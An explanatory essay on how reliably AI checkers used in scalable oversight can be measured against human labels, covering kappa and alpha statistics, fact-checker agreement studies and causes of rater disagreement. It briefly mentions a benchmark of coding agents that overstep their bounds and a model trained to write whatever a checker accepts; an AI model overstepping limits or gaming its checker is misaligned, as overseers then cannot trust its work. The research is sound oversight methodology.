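# Limits of ground truth when AI systems verify other AI systems

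## Ground truth, AI checkers and how agreement is measured

An AI checker is a model that judges another system's output, for example by deciding whether a claim is false, an answer is correct or a program broke a rule. Researchers also call it a verifier, a judge or a grader. Developers use AI checkers because models now produce far more text and code than people can read, and some of it is too difficult for most people to assess. Scalable oversight means supervising AI systems whose work people cannot reliably judge unaided, and many of its methods use an AI checker.

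An AI checker can be wrong, so its developers compare its verdicts with people's. But people who judge claims for a living often disagree about the same claim. It is therefore unclear how much anyone can learn from this comparison about the checker or the systems it supervises.

### One claim, one checker, one label

In a hypothetical case, a fact-checker (a human professional who researches claims and publishes verdicts) records the claim "Crime in this city has fallen by 40 percent since the mayor took office" as "true". Some months later, an AI checker searches for evidence on the same claim and returns the verdict "false". The fact-checker's verdict can matter in three places.

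The most obvious way to measure agreement is to treat it as a test, with the fact-checker's verdicts as the answer key. If the AI checker gives a different verdict on a claim, that counts as a mistake. Over a thousand claims, the share of matching verdicts is the AI checker's accuracy score.

Developers can also train the AI checker on the fact-checker's verdict, which pushes it towards saying "true" about similar claims. They can then use the AI checker's own verdicts as the reward signal for another model, which learns to write whatever the AI checker accepts. A bad verdict from the fact-checker can therefore affect the second model, even though that model is never trained on it directly.

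In ordinary use, there is no human verdict on the claim because nobody has researched it, which is why someone wanted a checker. The user has the checker's answer and its record on past tests, so any trust in the answer rests on human verdicts about other claims.

The ground truth is the correct verdict on a claim, where there is one, whether or not anyone has recorded it. A reference label is the recorded verdict that a test or a training run treats as correct. A reference label can fail to match the ground truth for more than one reason. In the crime example, if every available source shows a fall of 12 percent, the fact-checker got it wrong and the test contains a label error. But suppose that crimes reported to the police fell by 40 percent while surveys of victims show hardly any change. Two competent raters (a rater is any person who assigns a label, professional or not) could then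 look at the same evidence and defend different verdicts. In that case the claim is ambiguous, and there may not be a single ground truth for the label to match.

*DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to verify AI-written research reports, expresses the distinction in symbols. Each claim has a true label, which is not directly observed, and a human label, which stands in for it. A checker's usual score is the share of claims on which its verdict matches the human label. The true label is not used in the calculation, so correctly rejecting the mayor's 40 percent lowers a checker's score as much as wrongly rejecting a sound claim.

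### Verdict scales

People also have to choose a scale for the labels. The simplest has two values, true and false. Many fact-checking benchmarks use three: supported, refuted, and not enough information. Huang and colleagues use a similar scale of supported, inconclusive and contradictory, and they label a whole sentence "inconclusive" or "contradictory" if any part of it deserves that label. Under a more lenient rule, a long sentence with one doubtful clause might count as supported, even though the facts are the same.

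Journalists tend to prefer finer gradations. PolitiFact, an American fact-checking site, has six ratings: True, Mostly True, Half True, Mostly False, False and Pants on Fire. A Half True statement is partly accurate but omits important details or takes things out of context. A Mostly False one has an element of truth but ignores critical facts that would give a different impression. Two careful people might disagree about which of these fits the mayor's claim. The names are also conventions. PolitiFact used to call the fourth rating Barely True, with the same definition, though readers would not understand the two names in quite the same way.

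The Washington Post's Fact Checker column awarded Pinocchios instead. Glenn Kessler, for years its main author, said in an interview carried by Arizona Public Radio (2025) that the worst rating, four Pinocchios, was for a "complete whopper". To compare a four-Pinocchio verdict with a PolitiFact rating, a researcher must first decide whether it corresponds to False, Pants on Fire or both. Some of the disagreement between the two outlets will depend on that decision.

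### The argument in four premises

The worry about AI checkers can now take the form of a short argument:

1. Qualified humans disagree about the truth of claims.
2. So some reference labels are wrong, or are not the only correct label.
3. So nobody can show that an AI checker is better than its labels.
4. So nobody can show that a system under that checker's oversight is more reliable than the checker.

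Premise 1 is an empirical claim, and its importance depends on how often disagreement occurs. Disagreement on two claims in a hundred would be a nuisance for test builders, but on forty it would be a serious problem.

If a claim has one correct verdict and two raters disagree about it, at least one of them is wrong, so the step to premise 2 looks nearly conclusive. But a reference label need not be one person's verdict. It may come from a majority vote or a further review of the disputed cases, and it could be right even where individual raters were wrong.

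Premises 3 and 4 are about what people can demonstrate. A checker might be more accurate than every person who labeled its test, even if the test could not show it. That would make it harder to decide whether to rely on the checker, but it would not make the checker any worse. Premise 3 also assumes that agreement with the existing labels is the only evidence about a checker's quality, and premise 4 assumes that the checker's verdicts are the only evidence about the system it oversees. Much of the argument depends on whether these assumptions hold.

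### Measuring agreement

Inter-rater agreement is how often or how closely raters' labels match when they judge the same items independently. The simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of items on which two raters match. Artstein and Poesio's 2008 survey, *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, gives an example in which two people sort 100 utterances into statements and requests for information. Both choose "statement" for the same 20 utterances and "request" for another 50, so they agree on 70 percent.

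The percentage of items on which two raters agree is easy to understand but hard to compare across studies. Two people who pick labels at random, with equal probability, will agree half the time on a true/false scale, a third of the time on a three-label scale, and a sixth of the time on PolitiFact's six-label scale. An uneven spread of labels has a larger effect. If 95 percent of items belong to one of two categories and both raters assign labels at random in those proportions, they will agree on 90.5 percent of items. Artstein and Poesio point out that an impressive-looking agreement of 90 percent would then be slightly worse than chance.

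The statistician Jacob Cohen proposed the standard correction in 1960. Cohen's kappa is

kappa = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

where "observed" is the percent agreement, written as a proportion, and "expected" is the agreement that chance would produce if each rater kept their own habits but paid no attention to the items. To find the expected agreement for a true/false scale, multiply the two raters' shares of "true" verdicts, multiply their shares of "false" verdicts, and add the results. The denominator is the room left above chance, and kappa is the fraction of that room which the raters fill. It is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 at chance level, and negative below it.

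Suppose two raters judge 200 claims and agree on 85 percent of them. Each rater might call half the claims false, or each might call 90 percent false, as could happen with a batch of viral rumors.

| | Each calls 50% false | Each calls 90% false |
|---|---|---|
| Both say false | 85 | 165 |
| Both say true | 85 | 5 |
| They disagree | 30 | 30 |
| Observed agreement | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Expected agreement | 0.50 | 0.82 |
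| Kappa | 0.70 | 0.17 |

The raters agree on 85% of the claims in both versions. In the first, chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50, so kappa is 0.35 / 0.50 = 0.70. In the second, chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so kappa is 0.03 / 0.18, or about 0.17.

Kappa can be low even when raters almost always agree. Statisticians have called this a paradox, and it is common in work on AI checkers. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), two raters reviewed 100 edited texts to see whether each edit had changed the feature it was supposed to change. One rater said yes every time and the other said yes 98 times. They agreed on 98 percent of the texts, but the agreement expected by chance was also 98 percent, so kappa was 0.00. On another question, both raters said yes to everything, and kappa was undefined because the formula divides zero by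 zero.

*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents that overstep their bounds, reports a similar problem with AI checkers. The kappa between one checker, Gemini-3-Flash, and human annotators ranged from 0.85 to −0.02, depending on the category. After reading the checkers' reasoning, the researchers concluded that the negative values arose largely because some violations were rare. Rarity pushes expected agreement close to 1, so a few mismatches are enough to lower kappa sharply.

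The arithmetic is right, but I would not want it to excuse too much.

A checker that never reported a violation would get the same high percent agreement on those categories. In the rumor example, a checker that called every claim false would match either rater on 90 percent of claims, more often than the raters match each other, but its kappa would be zero. Artstein and Poesio defend the low values by arguing that reliability means being able to tell categories apart, and that where one category dominates, the test is agreement on the rare one. They show that kappa is then close to the share of one rater's rare labels that the other rater also gave. In the rumor example, one rater calls 20 claims true and the other agrees on only 5 of them, or 25 percent. A small correction lowers this to a kappa of 0.17.

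Raw and chance-corrected agreement are therefore both useful. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports percent agreement alongside the corrected measures because it helps to separate inconsistent judging from an artifact of lopsided labels. Comparing the two can also show that checkers are less consistent than their raw agreement suggests. *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025) compared three AI checkers with identical prompts and found an average kappa of 0.118. In one category they agreed on a high percentage of answers, but only because all three labeled nearly everything "false", and they did not agree on which answers were the exceptions.

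Measured agreement also depends on the number of steps on the scale. Landis and Koch (1977), in *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data*, analyzed the diagnoses that two neurologists gave to 149 patients in Winnipeg, using four classes from certain multiple sclerosis to doubtful or none. The neurologists chose the same class for 64 patients, or 43 percent, for a kappa of 0.21. Merging the top two classes into one and the bottom two into another raises agreement on the same diagnoses to 74 percent and kappa to 0.41. Collapsing PolitiFact's six ratings into true and false would probably have a similar effect.

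### More than two raters, and verdicts that nearly match

Cohen's kappa is for two raters. Fleiss' kappa handles more by counting the pairs of raters who agree. If two of three raters say "true" and one says "false", one pair in three agrees. Fleiss' kappa averages this proportion over all items and corrects for chance using the pooled labels of all the raters, while Cohen's uses each rater's labels separately. The difference is usually small. For the 100 utterances above, Artstein and Poesio get 0.341 with pooled labels and 0.348 with separate ones.

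Both versions treat all disagreements equally, so True against Mostly True counts the same as True against Pants on Fire. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement, can weight them differently because the researcher chooses a distance between each pair of labels. With squared distances on PolitiFact's scale, True against Mostly True counts as 1 and True against Pants on Fire as 25. Alpha can also be calculated with missing verdicts, which is useful when each rater has judged only some of the claims.

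But the steps may not be evenly spaced. PolitiFact defines both False and Pants on Fire claims as inaccurate, and Pants on Fire claims as also ridiculous. The gap between those two ratings may be smaller than the gap between Half True and Mostly False, or it may be a different kind of gap. The same verdicts give different alphas depending on the distances assigned between ratings, so an alpha for graded verdicts means little unless the reader knows which distances were used.

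Some studies report a correlation between ratings instead. Correlation measures whether two raters' scores rise and fall together, not whether they match. Suppose one rater gives five claims the scores 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on a six-point scale, and a harsher colleague gives them 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6. The correlation is a perfect 1, the percent agreement is zero, and kappa is about −0.19. The two raters are interchangeable for ranking the claims by accuracy, but they would publish different verdicts on every claim.

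### What counts as good agreement

Papers often translate kappa into words. The most common grades come from Landis and Koch, who called values from 0.21 to 0.40 "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect". They offered the grades as benchmarks for discussing the neurologists in their example and described the divisions as "clearly arbitrary", but later papers have repeated the grades much more often than that warning.

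Other fields use different thresholds. In content analysis, the systematic coding of texts, Klaus Krippendorff suggested 0.8 for good reliability and 0.67 for tentative conclusions, and later called even 0.8 a rather low standard. McHugh, in a guide for medical laboratories, considers anything below 0.60 inadequate. A kappa of 0.65 is therefore "substantial" for Landis and Koch, above McHugh's cutoff, and too low for even a tentative conclusion on Krippendorff's scale. Sampling error makes the grade less certain still. In McHugh's worked example, a kappa of 0.85 from 222 observations has a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.78 to 0.92, spanning two of Landis and Koch's grades.

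A universal threshold for agreement probably cannot exist, because the level needed depends on what the labels are for. Artstein and Poesio describe simulations by Reidsma and Carletta in which models learned successfully from very noisy labels when the disagreements had no pattern, but generalized poorly from much more consistent labels when the disagreements had a pattern the models could learn. Labels might therefore be good enough to train a checker but too poor to test one. High agreement also does not show that the labels are correct, since two observers can share a prejudice and both be wrong.

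## How often professional fact-checkers agree

Researchers have measured agreement among fact-checkers in two ways. Some compare the verdicts that different organizations have already published on the same claim. These comparisons have found agreement of 95 percent or more. Others hire several fact-checkers to rate the same list of articles. In that work, the fact-checkers all chose the same label for only about half the articles. Some of that gap is real, but much of it comes from the choice of scale and the way researchers counted agreement.

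### Finding two verdicts on one claim

Fact-checking organizations seldom check the same statement, so their verdicts are hard to compare. Lim (2018), in *Checking how fact-checkers check*, compared PolitiFact with the Washington Post's Fact Checker column and found that only about one statement in ten had a verdict from both. The sample was 1,503 fact-checks from 2013 to 2016, according to *FACTors* (2025), which introduces a larger fact-check dataset. The Washington Stand, a conservative news site, reports 77 identical or nearly identical claims in the published article. With two verdicts each, these claims make up 154 of the 1,503 fact-checks, which would explain the one-in-ten figure.

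The overlap is much larger when one outlet tries to check everything. During Donald Trump's presidency, the Washington Post built a database of 30,573 of his false or misleading statements. Markowitz, Levine and colleagues (2023), in *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers*, searched it for 513 statements that PolitiFact had rated Half True or worse, and found 77.4 percent of them. They also took 100 of PolitiFact's Trump ratings at random and looked for the same statements on FactCheck.org and Snopes, a site best known for debunking internet rumors. FactCheck.org had covered 21 of them and Snopes had covered 8.

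Deciding whether two outlets have checked the same claim also takes judgment. Two members of Markowitz's team separately reviewed the 513 statements, looking for a few words in common, the same topic, and dates no more than three days apart. They agreed on 92.8 percent and settled the rest by discussion.

*"Fact-checking" fact checkers* (Lee, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) used software to match claims checked by Snopes and PolitiFact. The software compared the outlets' one-sentence summaries of each claim by the words they shared, giving rare words more weight. It found 749 matches among 11,639 Snopes articles and 10,710 PolitiFact articles published between January 2016 and August 2022. One match paired the claim that five people died in the Capitol riot of January 6, 2021, which Snopes rated True, with the claim that only one person died, which PolitiFact rated False. These verdicts are compatible,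 but the pair counts as a mismatch because the ratings differ.

### The same verdicts on different scales

The highest agreement figures come from political advertising. Michelle Amazeen, a communication scholar, compared fact-checks of television ads from the 2008 and 2012 presidential campaigns. The American Press Institute's *Fact-checker agreement during U.S. presidential campaigns* gives figures for 53 claims from 26 ads in 2008 and 97 claims from 39 ads in 2012. At least two of PolitiFact, the Post and FactCheck.org had checked each claim. Agreement was between 95 and 100 percent for every combination of outlets.

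The outlets agreed on whether a claim was inaccurate at all. As Poynter (2017), a journalism institute's website, pointed out, Amazeen treated all degrees of inaccuracy as the same, so one Pinocchio and four Pinocchios would count as a match. Amazeen told Poynter that this was deliberate, because earlier work had shown little correspondence between PolitiFact's grades and the Post's.

Lim kept five grades. According to The Washington Stand's account of the published article, PolitiFact and the Post gave the same grade to 49 of the 77 claims, or 64 percent, for a kappa of 0.47. The two outlets agreed fairly often on outright falsehoods and obvious truths, but much less often on statements in the range of Half True and Mostly False.

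A 2017 draft of the same study has different numbers, which people still quote. In the draft's abstract, which the blog Marginal Revolution reprinted in *Checking how fact-checkers check?*, Lim reported a kappa of 0.52 and "little agreement" between the outlets. The published version reports a lower kappa, but its abstract uses milder language.

According to Poynter, the draft's own tables contradict another figure that made headlines, that 14 of 70 statements had received "two completely opposite ratings". One headline read that even fact-checkers can't agree on what is true. Poynter found that no claim had received the top grade on the five-point scale from one outlet and either of the bottom two grades from the other.

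The opposites appeared only after Lim divided the scale in half. Lim put PolitiFact's True, Mostly True and Half True on one side, along with the Post's Geppetto Checkmark (its top rating), one Pinocchio and two Pinocchios, and all the lower ratings on the other. Four claims had a Mostly False from PolitiFact and two Pinocchios from the Post, and three more had a Half True and three Pinocchios. The two ratings for each of these seven claims were only one grade apart, but the division made them opposites. Poynter counted 15 opposites rather than 14, so these seven were nearly half of the total.

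Merging grades tends to raise agreement, and matching verdicts on 80 percent of claims is a reasonable result for two labels. But merging also turned one-grade differences in the middle of the scale, where most of the differences were, into "true" against "false". Angie Holan, PolitiFact's editor, told Poynter that two Pinocchios could be equivalent to either Half True or Mostly False, which would mean there is no correct place to divide the grades into "true" and "false".

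Markowitz and colleagues compared the unmerged grades that the Washington Post and PolitiFact gave to 109 of Trump's statements and found a correlation of 0.45. Agreement was nearly perfect on statements that PolitiFact rated Pants on Fire, and it fell steadily from there to Half True, where the number of Pinocchios looked almost random. Most mismatches were by one grade, and only six were by two. In one of the larger mismatches, the Post gave four Pinocchios to Trump's boast that he had won awards for environmental protection, while PolitiFact rated it Half True because he had once received an award for donating land in New York State.

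The correlation of 0.45 probably understates how well the outlets agree. The Post's database held only statements rated two to four Pinocchios, so it left out the plainly true statements that both outlets would have recognized. Leaving out one end of the scale like this usually lowers the correlation.

The same gap in the data weakens Markowitz and colleagues' more reassuring conclusion that fact-checkers almost always agree about whether a statement is true or false, even if they differ over how false it is. The main comparison included only statements that the Post had found false or misleading and PolitiFact had rated Half True or worse, which left little room for disagreement over whether a statement was true or false. The researchers also searched the Post's database for 64 statements that PolitiFact had rated True or Mostly True, and found one. This is decent evidence of agreement,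 since the Post was trying to log every falsehood. However, a statement's absence from the database does not mean the Post judged it true, and the search could find only verbatim matches. The comparison with Snopes and FactCheck.org did not have this problem and found no conflicts over truth or falsity, but it covered only 21 statements.

### Which differences count as disagreement

Snopes and PolitiFact gave the same rating to 521 of Lee's 749 matching claims and different ratings to the other 228, or 30.4 percent. Lee and colleagues manually reviewed those 228 and sorted them by the reason the ratings differed.

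| Reason for the different ratings | Claims |
|---|---|
| Snopes has finer ratings, such as Miscaptioned or Scam | 98 |
| The outlets focused on different aspects of the claim | 59 |
| The claims were similar but not the same | 57 |
| Snopes found the claim Unproven, and PolitiFact, at a different time, found it False | 13 |
| Real contradiction | 1 |

Fact-checkers can rate the same claim differently because of a subtle difference in focus. Snopes and PolitiFact both looked into a claim that members of Congress had given themselves a 21 percent pay raise, and both found that salaries had not changed since 2009. Snopes rated the claim False, while PolitiFact rated it Mostly False because the budgets for lawmakers' offices had gone up.

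The one contradiction was about whether Ben Carson, a Republican politician, said that illegal immigrants caught voting should lose their citizenship. In a 2014 column, Carson wrote that this should happen to "anyone" involved in voter fraud. Snopes took "anyone" to mean immigrants and rated the claim Mostly True, while PolitiFact thought it could include any American and rated the claim Mostly False.

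Lee and colleagues take these results as a sign of high agreement. That is fair if the question is whether the two outlets tell the public contradictory things. But a test for AI checkers needs one label for each claim, and the labels differ in 171 (25 percent) of the 692 pairs that remain after excluding 57 that were not about the same claim. If a conversion table could reconcile all 98 pairs that differ because of the rating systems, 73 pairs, or about 11 percent, would still differ.

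Even the 11 percent may be too low. The researchers examined only the mismatches by hand, so nobody removed false matches from the 521 pairs that agreed. Both outlets rate most of the claims they check as false or mostly false, so the software could pair two different claims by mistake and still record an agreement.

Totals like these can also hide disagreement on particular subjects. In *Fact-Checking Polarized Politics*, Marietta, Barker and Bowser (2015) compared how PolitiFact, the Post and FactCheck.org handled three disputed subjects: whether climate change is real, how much racism matters and what harm the national debt does. They found substantial differences in both the questions the outlets asked and the answers they gave. According to Lee and colleagues' summary of the study, the outlets agreed about climate change and disagreed about the debt, and only PolitiFact had examined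 racism.

### Fact-checkers hired to judge the same articles

Hiring fact-checkers removes the matching problem because they all receive the same items and use the same labels. *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (Allen, Arechar and colleagues, 2021) reports a study that began with 796 web addresses from Facebook. The company's software had favored articles that covered civic or health topics, were spreading widely, or were predicted by its models to be false or misleading. The researchers discarded dead links and articles with no factual claim in the headline or opening sentence, then drew 207 at random from the rest.

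Three freelance fact-checkers, with more than 2,000 hours of logged experience between them, researched every article. They checked 20 as a trial, discussed their differences with the researchers, and then worked alone. For each article, they labeled the central claim True, Misleading, False or Not sure. All three chose the same label for 49.3 percent of the articles, two of the three agreed on 42.0 percent, and all three differed on 8.7 percent. Fleiss' kappa was 0.38.

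These figures can't be compared directly with Lim's, because unanimity among three people is harder to reach than agreement between two. When exactly two of three fact-checkers agree, only one of the three possible pairs matches. The average pair therefore agreed on 49.3 + 42.0/3 = 63.3 percent of the articles, almost exactly the rate at which PolitiFact and the Post agreed on Lim's 77 claims.

The fact-checkers also scored each article on seven scales, which Allen and colleagues averaged into one rating. The average correlation between two fact-checkers' ratings was 0.62 overall, 0.56 for the 109 political articles, and 0.69 for the other 98. On two of the scales, the fact-checkers judged whether the article was objective and whether its writing was unbiased, so the combined rating doesn't measure only truth. Including these scales may have lowered agreement on political articles.

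Allen and colleagues say that the discussion after the trial revealed "real, reasoned disagreements" among the freelancers rather than sloppiness. They also had four professional journalists who had just completed a prestigious mid-career fellowship rate the same articles. The journalists' ratings had an average correlation of 0.67, only slightly higher than the freelancers'.

Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023), in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, gave their fact-checkers less time because they wanted verdicts on popular news stories before any fact-checking organization was likely to have published one. Each day they took the most popular new article from each of five groups of outlets, ranging from liberal and conservative mainstream sites to low-quality sites with no clear politics. Six professionals from leading national media organizations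 were paid ten dollars an article to rate them within about two days of publication. A different group of six took over for the last two of the five studies. Most articles got five ratings, each of which was "true", "false or misleading" or "could not determine".

Fleiss' kappa across all the articles was 0.42, which the researchers call quite low. *Studies Show Professional Fact-Checking Is Subjective* (Arnold, 2024), a critical commentary, reports from the study's supplement that about 45 percent of articles received a unanimous verdict. That is a better result than Allen's 49.3 percent, because unanimity usually required five people to agree, compared with three in Allen's study.

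The disagreement affected the study's own findings. Aslett and colleagues tested whether searching online makes people more likely to believe false stories, using the most common professional verdict as the reference label. They then repeated the analysis with only the false or misleading articles whose label would have stayed the same if one fact-checker had switched verdicts. The effect was still in the same direction, but on the true-or-not measure it was no longer statistically significant in two of four studies. Having fewer articles may partly explain the loss of significance.

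More recent studies of other material have found similar levels of agreement. In *NewsBench* (2026), a benchmark for news reporting by AI systems, expert evaluators who verified claims reached an alpha of 0.39. One claim was that most states openly say the UN Security Council has a serious legitimacy deficit, and the experts could reasonably differ on whether the evidence supported "most". In *Decide less, communicate more* (2025), five experts judged each of five medical claims against the same research abstracts. Agreement stayed low after several rounds of improvements to the task, though for three of the claims all the experts independently answered that no abstract was relevant. Five claims are too few for a stable estimate.

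### Why published verdicts agree more

The main results are closer together than they first appear.

| Study | What the raters judged | Labels | Raw agreement | Chance-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American Press Institute | 150 claims in political ads | 2 | 95–100% | not given |
| Lim, published version | 77 political claims | 5 | 64% | 0.47 |
| Lee and colleagues | 749 claims | outlets' own scales | 70% | not given |
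| Allen and colleagues | 207 flagged articles | 4 | 63% per pair, 49% all three | 0.38 |
| Aslett and colleagues | 265 new articles | 3 | 45% unanimous | 0.42 |

On finer scales, pairs of outlets agree only slightly more than pairs of hired fact-checkers. The outlets agree much more only when researchers merge the grades or count only contradictions as disagreements. Lim's kappa is also somewhat higher than the other two, though kappas from different scales are not strictly comparable.

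Part of the remaining difference is probably due to the choice of claims. *Fact-check?* (2026) analyzes 115,952 verdicts from 39 organizations. Only 8 percent of the verdicts were "true", or 11 percent with "Mostly True" included. If two outlets labeled claims "true" or "not true" at random, each calling 8 percent true, they would agree 85 percent of the time. Aslett's articles were much more mixed. In the first study, the most common verdict was true for 102 articles, false or misleading for 37 and undetermined for 16. Raters who assigned those three labels at random in the same proportions would agree only about half the time.

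Organizations can also decline to check hard claims. *Fact-check?* lists checkability and available evidence among the conditions for taking on a claim, and a claim enters a comparison of published verdicts only after two organizations have chosen it. Even so, Nieminen and Sankari (2021), in *Checking PolitiFact's Fact-Checks*, judged that 92 of 858 PolitiFact checks, or 11 percent, covered claims that nobody could check, such as predictions and vague statements. By contrast, Allen's fact-checkers had to rate whatever Facebook's software had flagged, and Aslett's had to rate whatever was popular that day. They could answer that they were unable to decide, but that answer counted as a label, so it could itself cause a disagreement.

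An organization can also wait for evidence, whereas Aslett's fact-checkers had to answer while each story was new. In April 2021, Snopes gave an Unproven rating to a claim that the rapper DMX had received a COVID-19 vaccine days before a heart attack. PolitiFact rated the claim False three days later. If both outlets had waited, they might well have agreed.

Fact-checkers hired for studies also work without colleagues. By contrast, most of the professionals interviewed for *Show Me the Work* (2025) said that no one person is responsible for the final verdict, and an editor may catch an unusual interpretation before publication. Allen's fact-checkers had to decide for themselves what an article's central claim was, so two of them could disagree about an article because they were judging different sentences.

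Finally, the published verdicts are not independent, and fact-checkers who read one another's work will tend to agree whether or not they are right. PolitiFact's article on DMX cited the one from Snopes, and the American Press Institute describes such linking and citing as a habit among fact-checkers. The Washington Times (2012) reported that Glenn Kessler of The Washington Post met the heads of PolitiFact and FactCheck.org every six months or so to discuss their work. Kessler said that they rarely reached different conclusions, and that it caused "some consternation" when they did.

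It is hard to say how much each of these causes contributes. Researchers could learn more by hiring fact-checkers to rate Lim's 77 claims without seeing the published verdicts. If they agreed much more often than Allen's fact-checkers did, the choice of claims would be the main cause.

All the comparisons of published verdicts above involve American outlets, and repeating them elsewhere would be difficult. Lee and colleagues collected 843 fact-checks from the Australian Associated Press but concentrated on Snopes and PolitiFact, which had published many more. Full Fact in Britain and Pagella Politica in Italy write their verdicts as sentences, so a researcher would first have to turn them into labels. Where organizations use ratings, one label often mixes several properties, as with "legend" or "three Pinocchios", according to *VeriTaS* (2026), a benchmark built from their articles. The most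 studied American pair can no longer be compared on new claims. The Post abandoned its Fact Checker column after Kessler left in July 2025, according to the Duke Reporters' Lab (2026), which counts fact-checking projects around the world.

### How much disagreement there is for premise 1

Qualified humans do disagree about the truth of claims, so Premise 1 is true. How often they disagree depends heavily on the claims and the rating scale. Outlets that checked the same political ads disagreed in at most 5 percent of cases about whether a claim was inaccurate. On average, a pair of Allen's fact-checkers chose different labels for 37 percent of the articles. That includes cases where one chose Misleading and the other chose False. A simpler scale would merge those two labels, but the published figures do not show how many such cases there were.

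For AI checkers, the higher rate of disagreement is probably the better guide. Fact-checking organizations choose their claims, while an AI checker must handle whatever users or other systems send it. *Fact-check?* makes this point about Grok, the chatbot that people on the social network X ask to verify posts. No editor screens the claims Grok receives to remove doubtful ones, so professionals would probably disagree about these claims more often than about those in a published archive.

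## Why fact-checkers disagree

Two fact-checkers can disagree because one of them made a mistake. They can also disagree when both worked carefully, for example because the claim has two reasonable readings. Premise 2, that some reference labels are wrong or are not the only correct label, covers both cases. Replacing a label fixes an error only if the label was wrong, not if it was one of several defensible labels.

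### Five causes and their tests

Each of five common causes has a test: a change that should make the disagreement disappear if that cause is responsible.

| Cause | The disagreement should disappear when |
|---|---|
| A mistake | the rater sees the evidence they missed or misread |
| Different evidence or a different date | both raters use the same documents, as of the same day |
| An underspecified claim | someone rewords the claim so that it has one reading |
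| A different threshold | both raters apply the same written rule for labels such as "misleading" or "mostly false" |
| A contested value or causal judgement | possibly never |

A rater who changes a verdict after seeing new documents may have made a mistake the first time, or may have searched honestly and found different evidence. It was a mistake if the first verdict was unreasonable given the evidence the rater had. Snopes rated the DMX vaccine rumor Unproven three days before PolitiFact rated it False, and Snopes's rating was defensible at the time. A verdict based on a misread table is unreasonable no matter when it is issued.

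Fact-checkers can easily end up with different evidence for the same claim. Automated systems have typically read only the top 5 to 30 search results, according to *The Case for Claim Difficulty Assessment in Automatic Fact Checking* (2021), and for difficult claims a search engine may not rank the right evidence that high. If two people use different search terms, one could easily miss evidence that the other finds.

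Snopes rated a claim about a congressional pay raise False, and PolitiFact rated it Mostly False, but the two outlets checked slightly different versions. Snopes's version included the year 2022 and a collective vote, while PolitiFact's was only that members "gave themselves a 21% pay raise".

Lee and colleagues attribute the disagreement between Snopes and PolitiFact to a difference in focus. Neither outlet seems to have made a mistake, since they agreed about salaries and PolitiFact was right that the 2022 spending bill increased office budgets. The date doesn't explain the difference either, because the salary freeze covered the whole period. The cause could instead be different evidence, if the Snopes writer had not known about the office budgets. In that case, showing them the spending bill would settle the question.

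Rewording the claim would probably bring the outlets into agreement. If it were "Members of Congress raised their own salaries by 21 percent in 2022", both would presumably call it False, because money for staff and offices is not salary. A shared threshold would also work, even with the original wording. PolitiFact's definition of Mostly False requires an element of truth, so the outlets would only need a rule about whether a larger office budget is enough.

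Removing either the loose phrase or the scale's step for partial truth would therefore end the disagreement. This complicates counting disagreements by cause, because the count depends on which cause is tested for first.

Merging neighboring ratings is a crude test of whether mismatches come from different thresholds. When Lee and colleagues combined True with Mostly True and False with Mostly False, the number of mismatched pairs fell only from 228 to 193. Merging would reconcile the two ratings of the pay-raise claim, but most of the other mismatched pairs differed in some other way, such as a special Snopes label with no PolitiFact equivalent.

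The pay-raise disagreement can be fully explained without a contested judgement. A claim that members of Congress had enriched themselves at taxpayers' expense would be different, because people who agree about every figure in the spending bill could still disagree about whether a bigger staff budget enriches a politician. Causal claims can be just as hard to settle. Two fact-checkers may agree that crime in a city fell by 12 percent and that the claim "the mayor's policies reduced crime" is clear enough, but still disagree about whether it is true, because nobody can observe what crime would have been under another mayor.

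Disagreements are classed as contested judgements when the other tests don't explain them, so the number that appear contested depends on how well someone ran those tests. If neither rater found a document that would have settled the question, their disagreement could look like a clash of values.

### Disagreement as noise and as information

Researchers who collect labels have often treated disagreement as noise. They assume that each item has one true label, which raters sometimes miss because they are hurried, poorly trained or confused by the instructions. Training should reduce these mistakes, and a vote among several raters should cancel most of the rest, unless the raters all make the same ones.

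Some researchers treat disagreement among raters as information about the item. In *Truth Is a Lie* (2015), Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty called the idea that every item has one correct label a myth, and argued that a split among raters can reveal a vague item or a poor set of categories. In *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (2022), Barbara Plank proposed the term "human label variation" for cases where several labels are plausible, partly to distinguish them from errors.

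Good evidence supports the noise view's claim that raters make plain mistakes. Staliūnaitė and Vlachos (2025), in *DIS2DIS*, asked crowd workers to correct the claim "Gold is the highest an album can go". The accompanying passage described the Gold, Platinum, Multi-Platinum and Diamond awards in that order, so the right answer was Diamond, but 15 percent of the revisions put Platinum at the top and another 6 percent put Multi-Platinum there. The researchers concluded that people had stopped reading once they knew enough to reject the original claim. Reading to the end of the passage would have shown these workers that their corrections were wrong.

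The best evidence for the information view comes from work on whether one sentence follows from another. In *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences* (2019), Ellie Pavlick and Tom Kwiatkowski found that disagreement persisted when they collected more responses and when they gave people more context. If the disagreement were only noise, one answer should have stood out as more people responded, and the extra context should have helped them find it. The items came from five existing datasets that, as *The Extraordinary Failure of Complement Coercion Crowdsourcing* (2020) points out, had reported high agreement. A dataset can therefore have high average agreement and still contain items on which people are deeply split.

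Persistent disagreement does not prove that both answers are right, because raters can disagree systematically about an item that has one right answer. *The Extraordinary Failure of Complement Coercion Crowdsourcing* is about sentences such as "she started the book", where the reader has to supply a missing activity like reading or writing. The researchers thought the crowd workers' disagreements were too profound to dismiss as noise, but they also thought that only one label was typically correct. If many raters share a bad habit, a vote may simply reflect that habit.

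Some researchers look for groups of like-minded raters. In *ARGUS* (2026), students labeled comments as stories or not stories, with a kappa of 0.40. The researchers then sorted the students into two groups by how well each pair agreed, and kappa rose to 0.50 in one group and 0.61 in the other. They took this as a sign that the members of each group had similar perspectives. However, grouping people who agree will usually raise agreement within each group, even if some of their answers are random. A more convincing test would form the groups using one set of comments and measure their agreement on another.

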